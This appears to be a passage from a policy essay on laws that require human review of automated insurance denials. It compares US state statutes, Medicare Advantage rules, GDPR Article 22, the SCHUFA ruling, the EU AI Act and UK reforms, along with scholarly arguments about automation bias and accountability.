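One reason is that a person can answer for the decision. California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) requires a health plan that denies a treatment to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and argue. But a company can also answer for its software, by paying compensation or losing its license, and naming an employee may help the company avoid blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. A doctor who signs hundreds of refusals prepared by software would be in that position.

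Patients also need reasons they can contest. If an insurer tells a patient that her records show no physiotherapy, she can send the physiotherapist's notes, but she can do little if it tells her only that her request scored 31 out of 100. This supports requiring specific reasons more than it supports requiring human reviewers. A system that applies fixed rules can show exactly which condition a request failed, while a human reviewer may write only "not medically necessary".

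Another argument for human involvement is based on individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be judged on its own merits rather than by generalizing from others. Reuben Binns (2022) makes this connection in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. A predictive model always generalizes. Someone recovering slowly from a broken leg may object to losing coverage because similar patients went home sooner, even if the model is right about most of them. Supporters of California's law raised a separate concern about accuracy. They said in a statement published by the California State Senate that an algorithm lacks complete information about a patient's history and needs. That argument would be weaker if software could read the whole record.

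A person can also make an exception. Suppose a plan pays for a scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and a patient has an injury that makes physiotherapy dangerous. A reviewer can see that the rule makes no sense for her and waive it, if the insurer allows that. People can use this discretion unfairly, though, as judges did under the Kentucky bail reform mentioned earlier.

### A right to a good machine decision

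In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none of them justifies one. The grounds are accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind a decision, and harm to people other than the one it concerns. Automated systems should be compared with real officials, who also generalize from past cases and may give reasons that aren't their real ones. Huq writes about governments, but insurers' reviewers have the same weaknesses.

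Huq would not let machines do tasks they are technically unable to do. For other tasks, he would usually give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." He uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to cover due process, privacy and equal treatment as well as accuracy. At the hypothetical insurer, whose software wrongly decided 5.5% of psychiatric requests when the limit was 2%, this right would let a patient challenge the software itself. Winning would help every later patient, whereas persuading a human reviewer would help only her.

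An individual patient would find this right hard to use because she would need the software's error rate for patients like her, which some insurers don't record. A regulator could demand the tests on her behalf, but the right would still offer little to a patient whose case a good system had decided wrongly. If the law allows a 2% error rate and the software achieves 1%, the software meets the standard, but the patients in that 1% still need somebody to correct their decisions. Calibration also doesn't help when software accurately applies an unfair policy. These objections to Huq are good reasons to let people appeal to a person, which demands less than having a person make every decision.

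Colorado already has an insurance law closer to Huq's approach. SB 21-169 forbids insurers to use algorithms or predictive models with outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. The law covers machine learning that only "informs human decision making," so an insurer can't avoid the law by having an employee approve the decisions. Insurers must also maintain a system for checking whether their algorithms discriminate.

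### Rules that reviewers may be unable to carry out

Ben Green (2022) makes a different criticism of oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that people be free to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing on experiments like those described earlier, Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He thinks the rules therefore cause harm by making faulty systems seem safe enough to use, and that they shift responsibility from the agency that adopted a system, and the company that built it, to the employee who operates it.

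Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision and to produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency used the system.

Weak review may be better than none, since removing most employee checks made Robodebt far more harmful. But Michigan's record supports Green's argument, because many fraud findings there were wrong even when an employee took part. Human involvement may have given those findings credibility they didn't deserve.

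Reviewers' ability also varies, and an insurer can measure it. If an insurer tests its doctors with planted errors and finds that they catch half of the software's mistakes, it has the kind of evidence Green asks for. His objection is much stronger against laws that require a reviewer but don't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

### The one-way rule in US health insurance

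US health insurance rules mostly allow software to approve a request alone but require a qualified person to deny one on medical grounds. This leaves plenty of room for automation, because Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, its software approves 7,000 and people decide the other 3,000. At $40 a review, the insurer pays $120,000 instead of the $400,000 it would pay for people to review every request.

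The rule also counters an insurer's incentive to review too many approvals and too few denials, because it requires review only of the denials.

California's statute is unclear about whether software can approve care on its own. It forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and it mentions approvals by "health plan personnel" without requiring them to have a medical license. But it also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. If an approval counts as such a determination, software can't approve care either, which is how Brown and Grimm (2025) interpret the law in *Healthcare AI 2025*. Elsewhere, the statute treats approvals and denials separately, which favors the reading that software may approve care but not deny, delay or modify it. A cautious insurer might still want a court or regulator to confirm that reading.

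The federal rule for Medicare Advantage leaves a similar doubt. According to KFF, 2023 regulations and 2024 guidance forbid plans to decide medical necessity with software that ignores individual circumstances. A health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. But Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024) describes the ban on relying solely on AI as covering decisions to approve a service as well as to end one. Under the guidance, software may still predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, as long as the plan bases its decision on that patient's condition. The Trump administration did not finalize a separate 2024 proposal on bias in these plans' AI.

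### What the reviewer has to do

State laws differ in what they demand of the person who denies a request. The table compares four enacted laws and one bill.

| Measure | Limit on the software | What a person must do before a medical denial | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | May not deny, delay or modify care | A licensed professional decides after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | In force since January 2025 |
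| Iowa HF 2635 | May not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | From January 2027, a reviewer in the same or a similar specialty decides and signs specific reasons | AI limit in force since July 2026 |
| Georgia SB 444 | May not issue a denial before a review, or "supersede" the clinician's judgment | A clinical peer "participates" in the review | Takes effect in January 2027 |
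| Utah SB 319 | No separate limit | The person deciding uses "independent medical judgment" and does not rely solely on any other source | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Oklahoma HB 3675 | May not make the final decision without prior review | A "qualified human professional" reviews the decision | Not enacted when last reported in July |

"Sole basis" is the weakest of these phrases. If a doctor spends three seconds reading the software's recommendation and the patient's diagnosis code, then denies the request, the insurer could argue that the software was not the sole basis because the doctor also considered the diagnosis. Iowa therefore needs the stricter rules that take effect in 2027. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) will also entitle the patient's doctor to consult a reviewer within seven business days of learning of a denial, and will require a different reviewer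 to hear any appeal. Insurers must attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but not to whether the reviewer read the file.

An earlier version of the bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, used the same weak phrase, saying that software must not be the "sole basis" of a denial. The final *Senate Bill 444* (2026) instead requires a review before software issues the denial. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) summarizes this as review and approval by a licensed provider, which is stronger than the statute's wording. A clinician could "participate" in the review by answering one question from a colleague who never opened the file. The statute bars software from superseding her judgment, but she could still copy its answer.

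Utah's law comes closest to addressing automation bias. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person deciding to know about the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. That person must also use independent judgment unless they consult a specialist, but an inspector cannot see whether a judgment was independent. An insurer could produce better evidence by recording when the reviewer opened the medical records and how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

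A separate Mondaq article points out that Oklahoma's bill required review but did not require independent judgment or prohibit reliance on the software's answer. A professional could have satisfied the bill by reading a proposed denial and agreeing with it. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) listed the bill as pending on July 2, but Oklahoma's constitution requires regular sessions to end by late May, so it has presumably lapsed.

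These differences in wording matter less if regulators never check what reviewers do. None of the four enacted laws in the table sets a minimum reading time or requires insurers to measure how many errors reviewers catch. California does require periodic review of the software's performance and allows state officials to inspect the software.

Other states have passed their own versions. Arizona's 2025 law requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before an insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Washington's law, in force since June 2026, requires a licensed professional to examine much the same evidence as California's law does. Alabama's law took effect on October 1. In Indiana, an insurer may not use AI alone to downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than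 the one billed) unless a person has first read the medical record. The state also forbids doctors' offices to submit AI-prepared claims that nobody has checked.

### Patients and decisions outside these laws

Many patients get no protection from state rules. KFF explains that federal law generally exempts plans from state law when the employer itself pays the claims, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* overstates the exemption by applying it to all 156 million people with employer coverage. Federal law requires the exempt plans to give claims a "full and fair" review, but no regulation or guidance yet explains what that means when software decides.

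The state laws also mostly cover medical judgments. KFF notes that they don't necessarily apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the plan excludes the treatment. So even in a state where only a doctor can deny a claim on medical grounds, software could wrongly classify reconstructive surgery as cosmetic and reject the claim without human review. The wrong taxpayer number that made a therapist appear out of network was a similar administrative error.

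Federal policy may weaken the state laws. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws, and an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court. KFF says it is unclear whether the federal government can displace these protections. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order alone can't displace them.

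### Proposals for home and car claims

Legislators have begun to propose the one-way rule for car and home insurance claims. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5494 would bar car, home and flood insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a claim, with a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. Assemblyman Chris Tully, then its only sponsor, introduced the bill on September 14, 2026, and it was still in committee two days later, according to CollisionWeek's *New Jersey Bill Would Bar Insurers from Using AI* (2026).

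The penalty is large compared with the cost of compliance. If a review costs $40 and the penalty is $5,000, skipping the review saves money only if the chance of paying the penalty is below 0.8%. But the insurer could also comply by having an employee confirm each denial without opening the file. And if a low offer doesn't count as a denial, software could still offer $2,000 for $6,000 of damage. The Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) would have addressed low offers by requiring that a qualified person make any decision to deny "any portion of a claim." The bill died in committee that June.

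Another Florida bill, which died in March 2026, would have covered payments as well as denials. According to Mondaq's article on the state bills, it prohibited insurers from relying solely on AI to decide either. Unlike the one-way rule, it would have required insurers to involve a person even in small repair payments, where review cost more than it saved in the earlier example.

### Errors the one-way rule lets through

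The one-way rule does not prevent wrongful approvals. Insurers have their own reasons to look for these, and an overpaid repair mainly costs money. But an unnecessary operation can also injure the patient, and a doctor who profits from it has no reason to question the approval. Even where the law permits automatic approvals, insurers would need to audit a random sample of them.

Delay can harm patients as much as denial. California forbids software to delay care on medical grounds and sets deadlines for decisions. Iowa's limit on AI covers delay too, but its requirement for a specialist reviewer covers only denials and downgrades. Georgia's new provision mentions only denials, so software could delay care by repeatedly asking for more records without violating it, although other deadlines might apply.

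The software that prepares reviewers' files may also influence their decisions. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and three colleagues raised this problem in "The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review," a January 2026 article in *Health Affairs*. In their Stanford HAI brief on the article, they call human review of this kind "toothless." An AI summary may give a reviewer an idea of the right answer before she has read anything else. They also describe a concern that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations to cut costs.

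Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses more complex requests without an AI-written summary of the file or an AI recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time.

Insurers often reply that medical professionals already make the final decision on denials. According to Mello, they also complain of being wrongly vilified, but they haven't shared information that would show AI benefits their customers. A better objection would be the cost of banning summaries. If reading a whole file takes ten minutes longer than reading a summary, and a reviewer costs $150 an hour, a ban would add $25 to each of the invented insurer's 3,000 referred requests, or $75,000 in total. At $20,000 of harm per wrongful denial, the ban would be worth that cost if it prevented at least four of them.

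Banning AI summaries for insurance reviewers might not prevent any mistakes. A good summary can also point a tired reviewer to evidence in the patient's favor on page 140 of a record. Nobody has compared reviewers with and without AI summaries on cases with known answers, so the ban rests on a plausible but untested risk. An insurer that wanted an exemption could run that comparison and publish the result.

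Even without a summary, a reviewer under the one-way rule knows that the software did not approve the request. She may infer that something is wrong with the request, much as the clinicians in the earlier experiment seem to have read meaning into missing scores. The insurer could reduce this effect by adding to the reviewers' queue some requests that the software would have approved. If it added 350 of the 7,000, or 5%, they would make up about one in ten files in the queue. Patients whose requests were added would wait longer, but the insurer would learn whether its reviewers deny requests that the software classifies as clearly approvable.

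### Europe's rule on automated decisions

European data protection law restricts automated decisions based on how much they affect someone, whether or not the outcome is favorable. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a claim or charging a very high premium could qualify.

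Under the article's three exceptions, a company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. That intervention can come after the decision takes effect, so it may be an appeal rather than human review. Automated decisions that use health data require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A life insurer that automates underwriting from medical answers therefore needs more justification than an insurer that automates car claims.

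The word "solely" raises the same difficulty as "sole basis" in Iowa. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed part of that difficulty in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted her information and said its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

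The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer or end a contract. Otherwise the bank could say an employee had made the decision and the agency could say it had only supplied a number, leaving the customer with no one to question. By the same reasoning, if a European insurer almost always followed a contractor's estimate of how long a patient needs care, the estimate could count as the decision even though a doctor signed the letter. The admissions scores in Lee and colleagues' experiment barely changed officers' decisions, so they would probably not count.

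The Court didn't set a percentage at which a company draws strongly on a score. The share of final decisions that match the score would be useful evidence, but it isn't enough alone, because an independent reviewer would also agree with an accurate system most of the time. A better test would be whether decisions change when the score changes and the facts stay the same.

A later ruling made it easier for people to contest these decisions. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a customer refused a mobile phone contract, the Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

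### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since the clinicians in the earlier experiment misread missing scores despite a warning. Organizations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

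Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to examine each case. An insurer could price policies automatically while an employee monitored the results and had the power to stop the system. Such monitoring is better at catching a fault repeated across many cases than an isolated error in one file.

For private insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't list claims handling, or car and home insurance. So software that sets a health premium falls under Article 14, but software that denies coverage for a scan may not, although the GDPR still applies. US state laws on prior authorization cover the denied scan but not the premium.

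These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to listed uses from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed that date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, they will apply from August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### The UK's relaxation

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK version of Article 22. A company may now make significant automated decisions about people without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless the decision uses health data or other specially protected data. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The change took effect in February 2026.

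British law now also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement." An employee merely clicking to approve a refusal should not count as meaningful involvement, although the Act leaves open how much involvement is enough.

A British car insurer can therefore let software refuse a claim and have a person review it only if the customer objects. This costs much less than reviewing every refusal, and it helps people who notice an error and know how to challenge it, but others may get nothing from it, as the low appeal rates in Medicare Advantage suggest. An insurer could partly make up for this by also having a person review a random sample of uncontested refusals.

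### Whether the rules changed any outcomes

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these American or European rules reduced wrongful decisions. California's law has been in force for 21 months, but Stanford Health Policy notes that no public data show whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse for patients.

Medicare Advantage allows a rough comparison of denials before and after the federal regulations, which applied to coverage from January 2024. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing was about the same in June 2024 as in 2022. The rate might have risen without the rule, and one company's figures for a single month are weak evidence. But when patients appealed skilled nursing denials from that month, the largest insurers reversed nearly all of them, so requiring a professional to review denials did not prevent a large number of reversals.

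New reporting requirements may allow better tests of whether these laws reduce wrongful denials. Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report each quarter how many requests they deny, for which services, and whether they used AI or other software. Its insurance commissioner can investigate significant increases. Washington insurers must report the percentage of prior authorization denials made with the help of AI. Neither state's figures show whether patients were entitled to the care, so researchers would also need independent doctors to re-examine a sample of the denials. They could then compare how wrongful denials changed in states with and without new laws, as Neprash and Barnett did for the use of services under WISeR. Georgia's and Utah's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so researchers have less than three months to collect a sample of denials from before then.
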